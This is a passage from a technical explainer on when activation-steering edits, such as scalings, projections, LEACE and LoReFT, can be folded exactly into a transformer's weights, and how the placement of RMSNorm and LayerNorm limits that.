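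The bracketed matrix can go into W_D and the last two terms into its bias. But W_D doesn't take y as input, so it can't produce s ⊙ y, and the skip connection still adds y unscaled. The folded output would therefore be missing (s − 1) ⊙ y. For example, if y = −1, W_D a = 2 and s = 3, with no bias or added vector, scaling the MLP's output gives −1 + 6 = 5, while scaling the stream gives 3(−1 + 2) = 3.

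The number of trained parameters narrows down where RED edits the activations but doesn't settle it. Wu, Liu and colleagues report 0.26 million for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which fits two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 blocks (262,144 in total). Scaling and shifting the MLP's 11,008 hidden units per block would take about 0.7 million. The edited vector therefore has 4,096 entries, which is the width of both the MLP's output and the stream. Wu, Liu and colleagues name the MLP's output as the site, and an edit there can be merged into the weights and biases. To be sure about a particular implementation, we would have to check whether its code edits the vector before or after adding the MLP's output to the stream.

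RED+, the extended version of RED, also scales and shifts the queries, keys and values. When these edits act directly on the outputs of W_Q, W_K and W_V, the same formula merges them into the weights and biases.

An experiment with RED suggests that someone who has to fold at an uncertain or inconvenient site could train only the added vector v, which folds into the bias of W_D on either side of the addition. Averaged over three language-understanding tasks, RED scored 82.4 in full, 81.1 without the scaling vector and 70.0 without v, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from v. Three tasks are a small sample, though, and the 1.3-point loss from dropping the scaling vector could be larger elsewhere.

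### One scalar per attention head

A single number can also scale a whole activation vector. Stoehr, Du and colleagues, in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, search for a few activation vectors whose rescaling would flip a model's answer, for example from "France" to "Italy" after the prompt "Rome is in". A scalar that acts only at particular tokens is not position-independent and cannot be folded. But suppose a hook multiplies the output m_h of attention head h by the same number c_h at every token. W_O reads the heads' outputs directly, and we can use the column rule on each head's block of columns:

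Σ_h W_Oʰ (c_h m_h) = Σ_h (c_h W_Oʰ) m_h.

The fold leaves any bias on W_O unchanged. Setting c_h to zero turns off head h, and the fold then sets that head's columns of W_O to zero.

The scaling can also be folded into the value matrix if every head has its own. Since m_h is a weighted average of the head's W_V products, multiplying its W_V (and any bias there) by c_h also multiplies m_h by c_h. In many recent models, however, several heads share a value matrix, a design called grouped-query attention. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 heads but only eight value matrices, each shared by four heads.

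Suppose two heads share a value matrix, and two tokens have values of 4 and 0. Head 1 gives these tokens attention weights of 3/4 and 1/4, so its output is 3. Head 2 gives them attention weights of 1/4 and 3/4, so its output is 1. A hook that scales the heads by 2 and 0.5 would change the outputs from (3, 1) to (6, 0.5). Doubling the shared matrix gives (6, 2), and halving it gives (1.5, 0.5). No single factor can give both heads the right output, because it multiplies them equally. Folding the scalars into W_O still works, since each head has its own columns there.

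We could also give each head its own copy of the value matrix and scale the copies separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, this would quadruple the number of value vectors the model keeps in memory while generating text.

(IA)³ avoids this problem because its vector l_v multiplies the shared values. Every head in the group therefore receives the same edit, which the shared W_V can absorb.

### Recovering a scaling vector from two checkpoints

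If we have checkpoints from before and after a fold, we can look for the scaling vector by dividing each entry of the new matrix W′ by the matching entry of the old W. The fold scaled the layer's output if the ratio is constant along each row, and its input if the ratio is constant down each column.

In the first worked example, W had rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). After the row fold, the ratios are 2 and 2 in the top row and 0.5 in the bottom row, where the zero entry gives no ratio. The ratios are constant within each row, so the fold applied an output scale of (2, 0.5). After the column fold, the ratios are 2 and 0.5 in the top row and again 0.5 in the bottom row. They are now constant within each column, which corresponds to an input scale of (2, 0.5).

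Real checkpoints contain rounding errors. Many use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can change a weight by up to about 0.4% when it rounds, so the ratios along a row will vary slightly. We can estimate the scale of row i from all its entries at once with a least-squares fit:

s_i = (w_i · w′_i) / (w_i · w_i),

where w_i and w′_i are the old and new rows. If w′_i − s_i w_i is larger than rounding can explain, something other than a scaling has changed the row. For an edit that also added a vector, as in SSF, the shift is v = b′ − s ⊙ b.

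If an edit scaled both the input by t and the output by s, the ratio of each new weight to the old one is s_i t_j. The matrix alone cannot completely separate the two vectors, because doubling s and halving t leaves every product the same. A nonzero bias can fix the scale if the edit added no vector, since only s multiplies the bias.

The ratios of the edited weights to the original weights show where the scaling was folded in, which may not be where the hook applied it. When each head has its own value matrix, a scalar on a head can be folded into either the rows of W_V or the columns of W_O, and the two resulting models compute the same function. If a factor is zero, we can detect it by comparing the checkpoints, but we can't recover the original row from the edited checkpoint alone.

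### A short vector can make a high-rank change

Instead of taking ratios, we can subtract the old matrix from the new one. Porrello, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning*, write (IA)³ in this way, as original weights plus a change. For a scaled output, the change is

diag(s) W − W = diag(s − 1) W.

They use this form to average models that they trained on different tasks. If the averaging weights λ_t add up to one, then

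W + Σ_t λ_t diag(s_t − 1) W = diag(Σ_t λ_t s_t) W,

so the average of the scaled matrices is the original matrix scaled by the average vector.

The change to W depends on only one number per row, but it can have a high rank. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Row i of the change is row i of W multiplied by s_i − 1. If the rows of W are independent and no s_i equals one, the rows of the change are independent too.

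In the two-dimensional example, the change has rows (1, 2) and (0, −0.5), which are not multiples of each other, so its rank is 2. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with independent rows, a scaling vector of 4,096 numbers can make a change of rank 4,096. A low-rank update BA, like the one Sinii and colleagues added to W_D, needs 131,072 numbers to make a change of rank 16 in a matrix of this size.

A file format that stores fine-tuned models as low-rank updates cannot hold most scalings exactly. Even multiplying every entry of W by 1.01 changes W by 0.01W, which has the same rank as W. The format can hold scalings that leave most coordinates unchanged, because the rank of the change cannot exceed the number of coordinates whose factor differs from one. For instance, rescaling a single head in Llama-3.1-8B changes 128 columns of W_O, so an update of rank at most 128 can reproduce it.

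## Can a scaling or projection of the whole residual stream be folded?

An added vector folds into the residual stream easily because it can join any one term of the sum. A matrix has to act on every term. Suppose a layer takes in the stream x and adds W F(x), where F(x) is the vector that enters its write matrix W. A hook that multiplies the result by a matrix A produces

A(x + W F(x)) = Ax + AW F(x).

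The backward fold replaces W with AW and produces x + AW F(x). It misses (A − I)x, because x arrives over the skip connection, which has no matrix to change. This term is the general form of (s − 1) ⊙ y, which was missing when we tried to fold a scaling of the stream into W_D. *ReFT* calls the residual stream weightless for the same reason.

The same limit applies to a more flexible kind of steering. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) trains a classifier whose score contains squares and products of an activation's coordinates, then moves each activation along the gradient of that score. The gradient of a quadratic function is affine, so the edit has the form Ah + c and folds exactly into a linear layer just before or just after it. (The paper also proves that no smooth score beyond a quadratic gives an affine edit.) But if the edit acts on the residual stream after a layer's output is added,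 folding it into that layer's write matrix still leaves out (A − I)x.

Replacing AW with another matrix W′ doesn't help in general. W′ would have to satisfy (W′ − AW)F(x) = (A − I)x for every x, so the missing term (A − I)x would have to be a linear function of F(x). This is impossible in the MLP of a pre-norm block, because RMSNorm maps x and 2x to almost the same vector. Doubling x therefore hardly changes F(x) but doubles the missing term.

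Proposition 4.1 of Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, describes the difference for a layer with a fixed F. Changing W can add any linear combination of the features in F(x), but it leaves the x term as it was. Multiplying the stream changes x and W F(x) together. Only by doing both can we reach almost any combination Bx + C F(x): multiply the stream by B and use B⁻¹C as the write matrix. (The proof in the paper has (B − I)⁻¹ where B⁻¹ should stand. With B = 3 and C = 6, the correct write matrix is 2, which gives 3(x + 2F) = 3x + 6F. The printed formula gives 3x + 9F.)

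In their two-dimensional example, x and F(x) both lie on the first axis, and F is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The original layer returns (x + F(x), 0). Changing the write matrix can turn this into (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x)), while editing the stream can turn it into (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))). Suppose we want to double the output. At x = −1, the original layer returns (−1, 0), and a hook would change this to (−2, 0). A new write matrix can't do this because F(−1) = 0, so the output is (−1, 0) for any α₁ and α₂.

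It is less clear how much the extra freedom matters in training. Adila and colleagues trained low-rank weight updates, stream edits and a combination of the two on three models and three datasets. When they forced the two updates into perpendicular subspaces, the combination beat the best separate update in four of nine cases, tied in one and lost in four. It never won by more than 0.6 points.

### Removing a direction after every write

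The missing term (A − I)x is zero if A leaves x unchanged. A projection edit leaves x unchanged if it has already acted on x, because removing the same direction again has no effect.

Let d be a unit vector for formal tone, and let P = I − ddᵀ, so that PP = P. Suppose a hook applies P after every write to the stream: after the embedding, after each attention layer and after each MLP. The stream x that reaches the next layer then has no component along d, so Px = x. If that layer writes w, the hook produces

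P(x + w) = x + Pw.

This is what the layer would produce without the hook if its write matrix were PW. The same step works for every later layer, so the fold is exact once we replace every write matrix W with PW and every embedding row E_t with PE_t. The change to each W is −ddᵀW, which has rank one.

The fold must cover everything that writes to the stream. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the attention and MLP output matrices, the token embedding and the positional embedding. If a write matrix has a bias b, we must also replace b with Pb. Otherwise a bias with a component of 0.5 along d would add that component back to the stream at every token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which edits only six write matrices in some experiments, says that such an edit is exact for what those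 matrices add but does not affect other routes into the same coordinate.

The position of the hook also matters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could write the component back after a single removal. But a hook that runs only at the end of each block is not equivalent to projecting every write matrix. With the hook, the MLP still reads whatever attention wrote along d in the same block, whereas in the folded model W_O writes nothing along d, so the MLP receives a different input.

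Models that share one matrix between the embedding and the unembedding need a separate copy for the unembedding. Let f be the final normalized vector. The hooked model scores vocabulary entry t as E_t · f, while a folded model with a shared matrix scores it as (PE_t) · f. The two scores agree for every entry only if f has no component along d. The final stream has no such component, but the normalization gain can create one. With d = (1, 1)/√2, the stream (1, −1) is perpendicular to d, and a gain of (2, 1) turns it into (2, −1), which has a component of about 0.71 along d.

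### Amplifying or weakening a direction

Repeated edits compound unless the factor is zero or one. Suppose d now represents brevity, and we multiply the stream's component along d by 1.5 after every write. The embedding writes 2 along d, and the next layer writes 1.

After the first write, the hook turns 2 into 3, and a folded embedding writes 3 directly. The next layer therefore reads the same stream in both models and writes 1. The hook then multiplies the whole sum, giving 1.5 · (3 + 1) = 6, but the folded write matrix scales only the new write, giving 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

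For a general factor c, the hook gives c(2c + 1) and the fold gives 3c:

| Factor c | Hook on the stream | Fold into the writers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full removal) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (partial removal) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 (no edit) | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 (amplification) | 6 | 4.5 |
| −1 (reversal) | 1 | −3 |

The two agree only if 2c² + c = 3c, which means that c is 0 or 1. The same condition applies to each factor of a scaling vector that multiplies the stream coordinate by coordinate after every write. We can therefore fold the vector exactly into the writers if it deletes some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged.

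The gap grows with depth. If a hook multiplies the component by 1.5 at the end of each of 32 blocks, it multiplies the embedding's contribution by 1.5³², or about 430,000, while a fold multiplies it by 1.5 only once. Choosing a different factor for each writer doesn't fix this. In the example, the first write must be 3 when the second layer reads it and 4.5 at the end, but a fixed write matrix can give it only one value.

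Glass and colleagues amplify a direction by replacing W with W + a ddᵀW, and write that this matches the activation edit h + a d(dᵀh). With a = 0.5, this is the factor of 1.5 above. The equivalence holds if h is the output of the write matrix before it joins the stream, and their derivation does treat h as W times its input. But they introduce projection steering as an edit of the activation stream in all layers. If h is the stream, the equivalence holds for full removal but fails for amplification and partial removal.

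Glass and colleagues' brevity edit should therefore count as an edit of layer outputs. They changed only W_O and W_D, and gave each layer its own strength because a uniform a = 1 had made models produce degenerate text. Across five models, the mean length of answers to requests for a brief summary fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. To reproduce this with hooks, we would have to multiply the output of each of those matrices before it is added to the stream. Applying the same strengths to the stream itself would also amplify the embedding's contribution, and would amplify the outputs of early layers again at every later layer.

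### An edit at a single layer

Suppose a hook removes a direction only once, after block 10. The stream there is the sum of the embedding and 20 layer outputs. Projecting the direction out of all 21 terms would also remove it from the stream that the first ten blocks read.

Folding the deletion of a coordinate into the embedding can give a different result from deleting it after a layer, because the layer may use that coordinate. For example, suppose a model has one layer and a stream with two coordinates. The first coordinate records whether a sentence's subject is plural, and the second records which verb form should follow. The embedding writes (2, 0), and the layer (leaving out normalization) copies the first coordinate into the second, so the stream becomes (2, 2). A hook that then deletes the first coordinate leaves (0, 2). If we instead delete it from the embedding, the layer copies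 a zero and the stream stays at (0, 0).

Folding the projection forward, by replacing each later read matrix R with RP, also fails. Suppose the hook deletes a 2 from the first coordinate and a later layer then adds 5. The coordinate holds 5 with the hook and 7 without it. After the fold, the readers receive 0 from that coordinate, because P removes the later layer's 5 along with the 2.

Some matrices avoid the problem because the earlier readers can undo them. An orthogonal matrix Q, such as a rotation or a reflection, preserves the length of every vector, and its inverse is Qᵀ. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for making models smaller, relies on RMSNorm without its gain commuting with Q, so that if x normalizes to n, Qx normalizes to Qn. To fold a single application of Q, we first fold each gain into the matrices that read its output, then replace every earlier write matrix W with QW and every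 earlier read matrix R with RQᵀ. Each earlier reader receives Qn instead of n and computes RQᵀQn = Rn, as before. The stream arrives at the site as Qx, which is what the hook would have produced, and the later layers need no change. If the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, the unembedding again needs its own copy.

LayerNorm doesn't commute with every Q, because subtracting the mean removes the component along one fixed direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that *SliceGPT* avoids this problem by first moving the subtraction into adjacent linear layers. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), another compression method, changes the skip connections so that they apply its rotations. That is an option for any stream edit, but it changes the architecture, so the result isn't a fold.

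*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) describes a common way to switch a concept for its opposite, which replaces h with h − 2s(sᵀh). If s has length one, this is a reflection, so the invariance lets us fold it exactly at a single site in a model with RMSNorm. Full removal, h − s(sᵀh), has no inverse, so no change to the earlier readers can recover what it deletes. Partial removal and amplification have inverses, but they change the length of the stream, so the earlier normalizations would divide by the wrong number.

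Scaling the whole stream by one positive number c at a single site can also be folded. We multiply every earlier write by c, and RMSNorm cancels the factor before it reaches any earlier reader. The folded model matches the edited one exactly if we also multiply ε by c² in the earlier normalizations.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does more than remove a fixed direction. Given activations labeled by, for example, whether each token is a noun, it finds an affine edit after which no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation. Of the many affine edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

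For two classes, let δ be the difference between their average activations, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which we assume is invertible. Then the formula in *LEACE* reduces to

e(x) = Mx + (I − M)μ, where M = I − δδᵀΣ⁻¹ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, in coordinates where the activations have equal variance in every direction. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that LEACE becomes the ordinary projection edit if the activations' coordinates are already uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. Otherwise M usually isn't symmetric, so it doesn't remove δ by orthogonal projection. But the fold only requires MM = M, which still holds.

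The constant needs separate treatment. Write c = (I − M)μ, and note that Mc = (M − MM)μ = 0. If a hook applies the same eraser after a first write x₀ and again after a second write w, the result is

M(Mx₀ + c + w) + c = Mx₀ + Mw + c.

The second application deletes the first c and adds it again. So we fold M into every writer, including any biases, but add c only once, to the rows of the embedding matrix.

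For example, let δ = (1, 0) and μ = (3, 1), and let Σ have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Then M has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1), c = (2, 0), and the eraser turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂ + 2, x₂). The eraser leaves a first write of (4, 2) unchanged. Adding a second write of (1, 3) gives (5, 5), which the eraser turns into (7, 5). With the fold, the first writer contributes (2, 2) + (2, 0) and the second contributes (3, 3), which also sum to (7, 5). Adding c at both writes would have given (9, 5).

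This fold requires one eraser for all layers, but the class averages usually differ from layer to layer. A shared M would have to send every layer's δ to zero, so it would remove more than one direction unless the δs were all parallel. The concept scrubbing procedure in *LEACE* instead fits a new eraser for each layer, from first to last. On the raw stream this would rule out the fold, because the second eraser would have to act on everything the first had left in the stream.

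But concept scrubbing applies each eraser just after normalization, where it can be folded forward. The skip connection carries the unedited stream past the site, and each matrix R that multiplies the normalized vector becomes RM, with an added bias of Rc, where M and c are specific to that layer. *LEACE* used concept scrubbing to measure how much models rely on part-of-speech information. Erasing this information raised LLaMA-7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left the error at 0.69.

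Gaintseva and colleagues fold LEACE and their own affine edits at another convenient site, the attention output before it is added to the residual stream. W_O absorbs M, and its bias absorbs c. Each layer can have its own eraser here too, and each eraser adds its own constant because none acts on another's output.

### LoReFT at every token

LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT*, replaces the part of an activation that lies in a small trained subspace. Let the r rows of a matrix L be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and let K and k be a trained matrix and vector. LoReFT computes

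h + Lᵀ(Kh + k − Lh) = (I − LᵀL + LᵀK)h + Lᵀk.

The right-hand side has the form Ah + c. For example, with L = (1, 0), K = (0, 2) and k = 1, LoReFT maps (h₁, h₂) to (2h₂ + 1, h₂).

In their experiments, the developers of *ReFT* edit only some tokens at the start and end of the prompt, which no fold can reproduce. If we apply the same edit at every token, the result depends on the site:

| Site of the edit | Fold | Exact? |
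|---|---|---|
| Output of W_O or W_D, before it joins the stream | W becomes AW, and b becomes Ab + c | Yes |
| Normalized vector | Each reader R becomes RA, with an added bias Rc | Yes |
| Token embedding, before the first block | Each row E_t becomes AE_t + c | Yes, with a separate unembedding |
| Stream after a layer's output joins it | AW and Ab + c leave out (A − I)x | Not in general |

At the first of these sites, the matrix changes by Lᵀ(K − L)W, which has rank at most r. A low-rank update file can therefore store this change, but c still needs a bias.

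The last row is the site that *ReFT* uses. The paper describes a low-rank update of W_O as similar to its edit of the stream, but the update lacks the (A − I)x term.

Editing every writer removes this difference only if all sites share the same L, K and k, and A satisfies AA = A. The second condition holds, for example, if KLᵀ = 0, which means the replacement values don't depend on the part of h that they replace. If both conditions hold, LoReFT folds in the same way as LEACE, with c added once. In *ReFT*, however, each layer has its own trained parameters.

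We also can't fold the steering method that Adila and colleagues recommend exactly into the write matrices, so it has to stay a hook or become an extra layer in the model. In its linear form, it replaces h with h + W₂W₁h after the skip connection, with separate trained matrices in every layer. They chose this site because it covers the whole stream, and they report average accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning.

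## How does normalization limit what can be folded?

LoReFT and concept scrubbing both fold exactly if the hook acts just after a normalization, and generally don't if it acts on the raw stream. An added vector also behaves differently on the two sides of a norm. The two formulas show why:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + b

Here var(x) is the average squared distance of the coordinates from their mean, and b is a learned bias. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a faster version of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. In their experiments, it performed about as well as LayerNorm and reduced running time by 7% to 64%. If b is zero and the coordinates of x average to zero, the two norms give the same result.

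In both formulas the denominator depends on the token's own vector, while g and b are the same for every token.

### An edit after the norm

An edit after the norm only has to combine with constants. As we saw with SSF, we can fold a scale into the norm's gain and a shift into LayerNorm's bias. With RMSNorm, which has no bias, the shift goes into biases on the linear layers that take the normalized vector as input.

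A scale can be folded into the norm's gain only if the hook changes the input to every matrix that uses the norm's output. In a LLaMA-style block, the first norm supplies W_Q, W_K and W_V, so changing its gain rescales the input to all three. To rescale only W_V's input, we have to multiply the columns of W_V instead.

Gemma models store a vector w and use 1 + w as the gain, as the documentation of the software project Forgather notes for Gemma 3. To scale the gain by s, we must store s ⊙ (1 + w) − 1. If w = 0.2 and s = 2, the gain should rise from 1.2 to 2.4, so the new stored value is 1.4. Doubling w to 0.4 would raise the gain only to 1.4.

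*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) merges all of LayerNorm into the next layer, including the division by the standard deviation. This works for analysing one token, because the derivation holds the standard deviation constant. But the standard deviation differs from token to token, so a fold into fixed weights has to leave the division in the norm.

### A vector added before the norm

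Suppose a hook adds v = (1, 0) just before an RMSNorm whose gain is 1 in both coordinates, and ignore ε.

- For x = (3, 4), the denominator is √12.5 ≈ 3.536 and the normalized vector is (0.849, 1.131). Adding v gives (4, 4), which normalizes to (1, 1). The output moves by about (0.152, −0.131).
- For x = (30, 40), the normalized vector is again (0.849, 1.131). Adding v gives (31, 40), which normalizes to (0.866, 1.118). The output moves by only about (0.018, −0.014).

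Without the hook, the two tokens have the same vector after the norm, but reproducing the hook's effect requires a different correction for each. So no constant added after the norm can replace the hook, and neither can any other function of the normalized vector.

This rules out the forward fold, but the backward fold into W_O or W_D still works, because it adds v before the norm. The effective strength of the bias then varies from token to token by exactly the same amounts as the hook's.

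For a v that is small compared with x, we can estimate the strength. Write r for the denominator and n for x/r. With a gain of 1, the output moves by approximately

(v − mean(n ⊙ v) n) / r.

Zhang and Sennrich derive the matrix behind this formula in their analysis of gradients. For x = (30, 40), the formula gives (0.018, −0.014), as above. For x = (3, 4), it gives (0.181, −0.136), where the first coordinate is too large because v is no longer small relative to x.

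The division by r means that a given v has less effect on a token with a larger stream vector. *GeoNorm* (2026) notes that the length of the stream typically grows with depth in pre-norm models, so a steering vector usually has to be longer in a late block to have the same immediate effect. (It may have almost no effect on the first token, whose activations are often unusually large.)

The effect of adding v also depends on its direction. The subtracted term removes the part of v that points along x, since lengthening x doesn't change its normalized version. For example, adding (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 4) gives (3.6, 4.8), which has the same normalized version.

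Batch normalization avoids this problem, but only after training, when its mean and variance are frozen. If it divided both of our tokens by 3.536, adding v would move both outputs by (0.283, 0), and a bias of (0.283, 0) after the norm would reproduce the hook. During training, it computes the mean from the current batch, so adding v to every example raises the mean by v, and subtracting the mean removes v.

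### What a normalization erases

RMSNorm returns the same vector for x and for any positive multiple of x, apart from the effect of ε. LayerNorm does too, and it also removes any constant added to every coordinate. In a pre-norm model with LayerNorm, the steering vectors (3, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0) therefore have the same effect. They differ by 2 in every coordinate, and this difference stays in the residual stream, but LayerNorm removes it from the input to every component that reads the stream.

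For the same reason, we can fold LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean into earlier layers. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this by subtracting the average of each column of a weight matrix from that column. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) becomes one with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). For the input (3, 1), the old matrix gives (5, 1) and the new one gives (2, −2), which is (5, 1) minus its mean of 3. Once a layer's output always has mean zero, RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm exactly.

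On a residual stream, this is the projection fold from the previous section, where all of d's coordinates are equal. Removing an ordinary direction from every write also changes what the earlier layers read, but removing this one doesn't, because LayerNorm already removes it from their inputs.

Guo and colleagues report that the replacement makes whole models run 2% to 12% faster without changing their predictions. A nonlinear function such as ReLU between the matrix and the norm generally prevents the replacement by making the mean nonzero again. Concatenating separate branches also prevents it.

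Rotations commute with gain-free RMSNorm because its denominator r depends only on the length of x, which an orthogonal matrix Q doesn't change:

N(Qx) = Qx / r = Q(x / r) = Q N(x).

A gain usually breaks this equality. Let Q turn (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁), and let g = (2, 1). If we normalize (3, 4) with this gain and then rotate, we get (−1.131, 1.697). If we rotate first, we get (−2.263, 0.849), because the gain now doubles a different coordinate. *SliceGPT* therefore moves each gain into the next matrices before it rotates anything.

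*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) extends the method to changes of coordinates that don't preserve length. Each norm gets an extra matrix that undoes the change before the norm computes its denominator. This would also solve a problem from the previous section, where a single amplification of the stream made the earlier norms divide by the wrong number. But standard software could no longer load the model with these extra matrices in its norms.

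### Where each design puts its norms

The designs discussed so far place the norm before the layer. Others place it elsewhere, which changes what a bias on the write matrix does. In this table, F is an attention layer or an MLP, and v is a bias on W_O or W_D.

| Design | Layer's result | Examples | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | x + F(N(x)) | LLaMA, Qwen2.5 | Shifts the stream by v |
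| Norms on input and output | x + N₂(F(N₁(x))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | Enters N₂, so the shift varies by token |
| Norm on output only | x + N(F(x)) | OLMo 2 | Enters N, so the shift varies by token |
| Post-norm | N(x + F(x)) | The original transformer | Shifts the sum by v before the norm |

The technical reports confirm the two middle rows. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes RMSNorm on both the input and the output of every attention and feedforward layer, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the same combination. Raschka also finds it in Gemma 4, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) explain in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that they moved the norm from each layer's input to its output to make training more stable for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

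"Post-norm" can refer to two designs that are very different for folding. *LayerRoPE* (2026) classifies OLMo 2 as post-norm, and the Gemma reports use the same word for their output norms. But *LayerRoPE* notes in a footnote that OLMo 2 normalizes the layer's output before the addition, whereas the original transformer normalizes the sum.

#### Norms on a layer's output

In Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, W_D a passes through a norm before it is added to the stream. Suppose W_D a is (3, 4) at one token and (30, 40) at another, again with a gain of 1. A bias of (1, 0) on W_D then shifts the stream by (0.152, −0.131) at the first token and (0.018, −0.014) at the second. A hook on the stream would shift it by (1, 0) at both tokens.

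A larger bias doesn't help, because the norm fixes the size of the layer's whole contribution. With a bias of (1000, 0), the layer writes about (1.41, 0.01) at the first token, which leaves almost nothing of what the MLP computed.

Shifting the stream by v requires a new parameter, a bias added after the output norm. Replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm to get a bias would change the model, because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. However, we can fold a vector added before the first block into the embedding without a new parameter, because the embedding joins the stream without passing through an output norm.

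OLMo 2 also allows a partial forward fold. Its layers read the stream without normalizing it, so each read matrix R in the later blocks could receive a bias Rv. But v would still have to be added to the stream before the final norm. Because OLMo 2 has no biases, this approach would require many new ones, whereas adding a bias after one output norm requires only one.

A vector that scales what the layer adds to the stream folds exactly into the gain of the output norm, but a projection generally doesn't fold here. Suppose W_D a = (3, 4), the output norm has a gain of (2, 1), and a hook removes the direction d = (1, 1)/√2 from the norm's output. The norm outputs (1.697, 1.131), which the hook changes to (0.283, −0.283). If we project W_D instead, the norm's input becomes (−0.5, 0.5). Normalization enlarges this to (−1, 1), and the gain turns it into (−2, 1). This is much larger than the hook's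 result, points roughly the opposite way, and has a component along d again. Removing a direction from Gemma 2 by projecting its write matrices is therefore a different edit from the hook.

Leaving out the output norm causes large errors even in analysis. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits the attention output of OLMo 3, which has the same design as OLMo 2, into contributions from single heads. Without the norm, the reconstructed total was 3.05 times the correct value. Multiplying each contribution by the gain and dividing it by the token's root mean square brought the ratio to 0.9999. The paper calls this a fold, but the divisor changes with every token, so it can't be built into a fixed weight.

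A vector added before the output norm can still steer a model well. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors on Gemma 3 12B and added them to the MLP's output before the norm. In one task, they trained the model to prefer risky or safe options and tested whether it could then describe this preference. On the three tasks without a hidden trigger, the vectors did as well as low-rank weight updates or better. Wang and colleagues added the vectors only at selected tokens, so these edits don't fold. If they had added the same vector at every token, a bias on W_D would have matched it exactly.

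#### Norms on the stream itself

In a post-norm model, the norm's output is the stream, which feeds both the next layer and the next skip connection. If a hook scales this stream by s and adds v, LayerNorm's gain and bias can absorb both changes exactly, as with SSF, because nothing bypasses the norm.

For example, let the vector before the gain be (1, −1), with g = (2, 1) and b = (0, 1). The stream is (2, 0), and a hook with s = (3, 0.5) changes it to (6, 0). The folded norm has gain (6, 0.5) and bias (0, 0.5) and also gives (6, 0).

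Hooks at every layer can also be folded, since each layer's factor goes into that layer's own gain. But the gain multiplies each coordinate separately, so it can't absorb a projection along a direction that mixes coordinates. Few current language models allow edits to be folded into the gain this way. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) describes pre-norm as the more widespread design.

### When the model normalizes queries and keys

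Some models also normalize the queries (the W_Q products) and keys (the W_K products), which attention compares. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) proposed dividing each head's queries and keys by their lengths, so that a comparison depends only on the angle between them. Newer models use RMSNorm instead. The Qwen3 developers added it when they removed the biases on W_Q, W_K and W_V, according to their report, as quoted in *The novelty exposed* (2026). Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 also use it. Walsh and colleagues explain that this normalization stops attention scores from growing so large that training fails.

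The key scaling vector of (IA)³ can act before or after this norm. If the hook acts on the output of W_K, the vector folds into the rows of W_K as before, but the norm then undoes part of the scaling. If the hook acts on the normalized keys, which attention uses, the vector folds into the norm's gain.

With a gain of 1, a key of (3, 4) normalizes to (0.849, 1.131). Scaling by (2, 1) after the norm gives (1.697, 1.131), while scaling W_K by the same factors gives (1.177, 0.784). Scaling W_K by (2, 2) leaves the normalized key unchanged, so doubling the keys this way would not sharpen attention.

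The gain's size determines how much it can absorb. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes norms that compute one denominator per head from norms that compute a single denominator for all heads.

- Gemma 3 and Qwen3 normalize each head separately, and their standard implementations use one gain for all the key heads in a layer. The gain can therefore absorb a scaling vector only if it is the same for every head.
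- OLMo 2 normalizes all heads together and has a separate gain entry for each coordinate of each head, so any key scaling vector fits. Putting the scale into W_K would be worse here than in Qwen3. Enlarging one head's keys raises the common denominator and shrinks the keys of all the others.

None of these norms acts on the values, so the value scaling vector still folds into W_V.

### The same algebra in other tools

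Quantization methods, which store numbers in fewer bits, use norm folds to make activations easier to round. If one coordinate ranges up to 60 and another only up to 0.5, a rounding grid coarse enough for the first loses most of the second. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, divide the norm's gain and bias by a vector s and multiply the columns of the next matrix by s. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Suppression+*, also subtract a shift z, which helps with coordinates whose values all lie far to one side of zero. For a LayerNorm followed by a matrix W with bias c, the two steps together are

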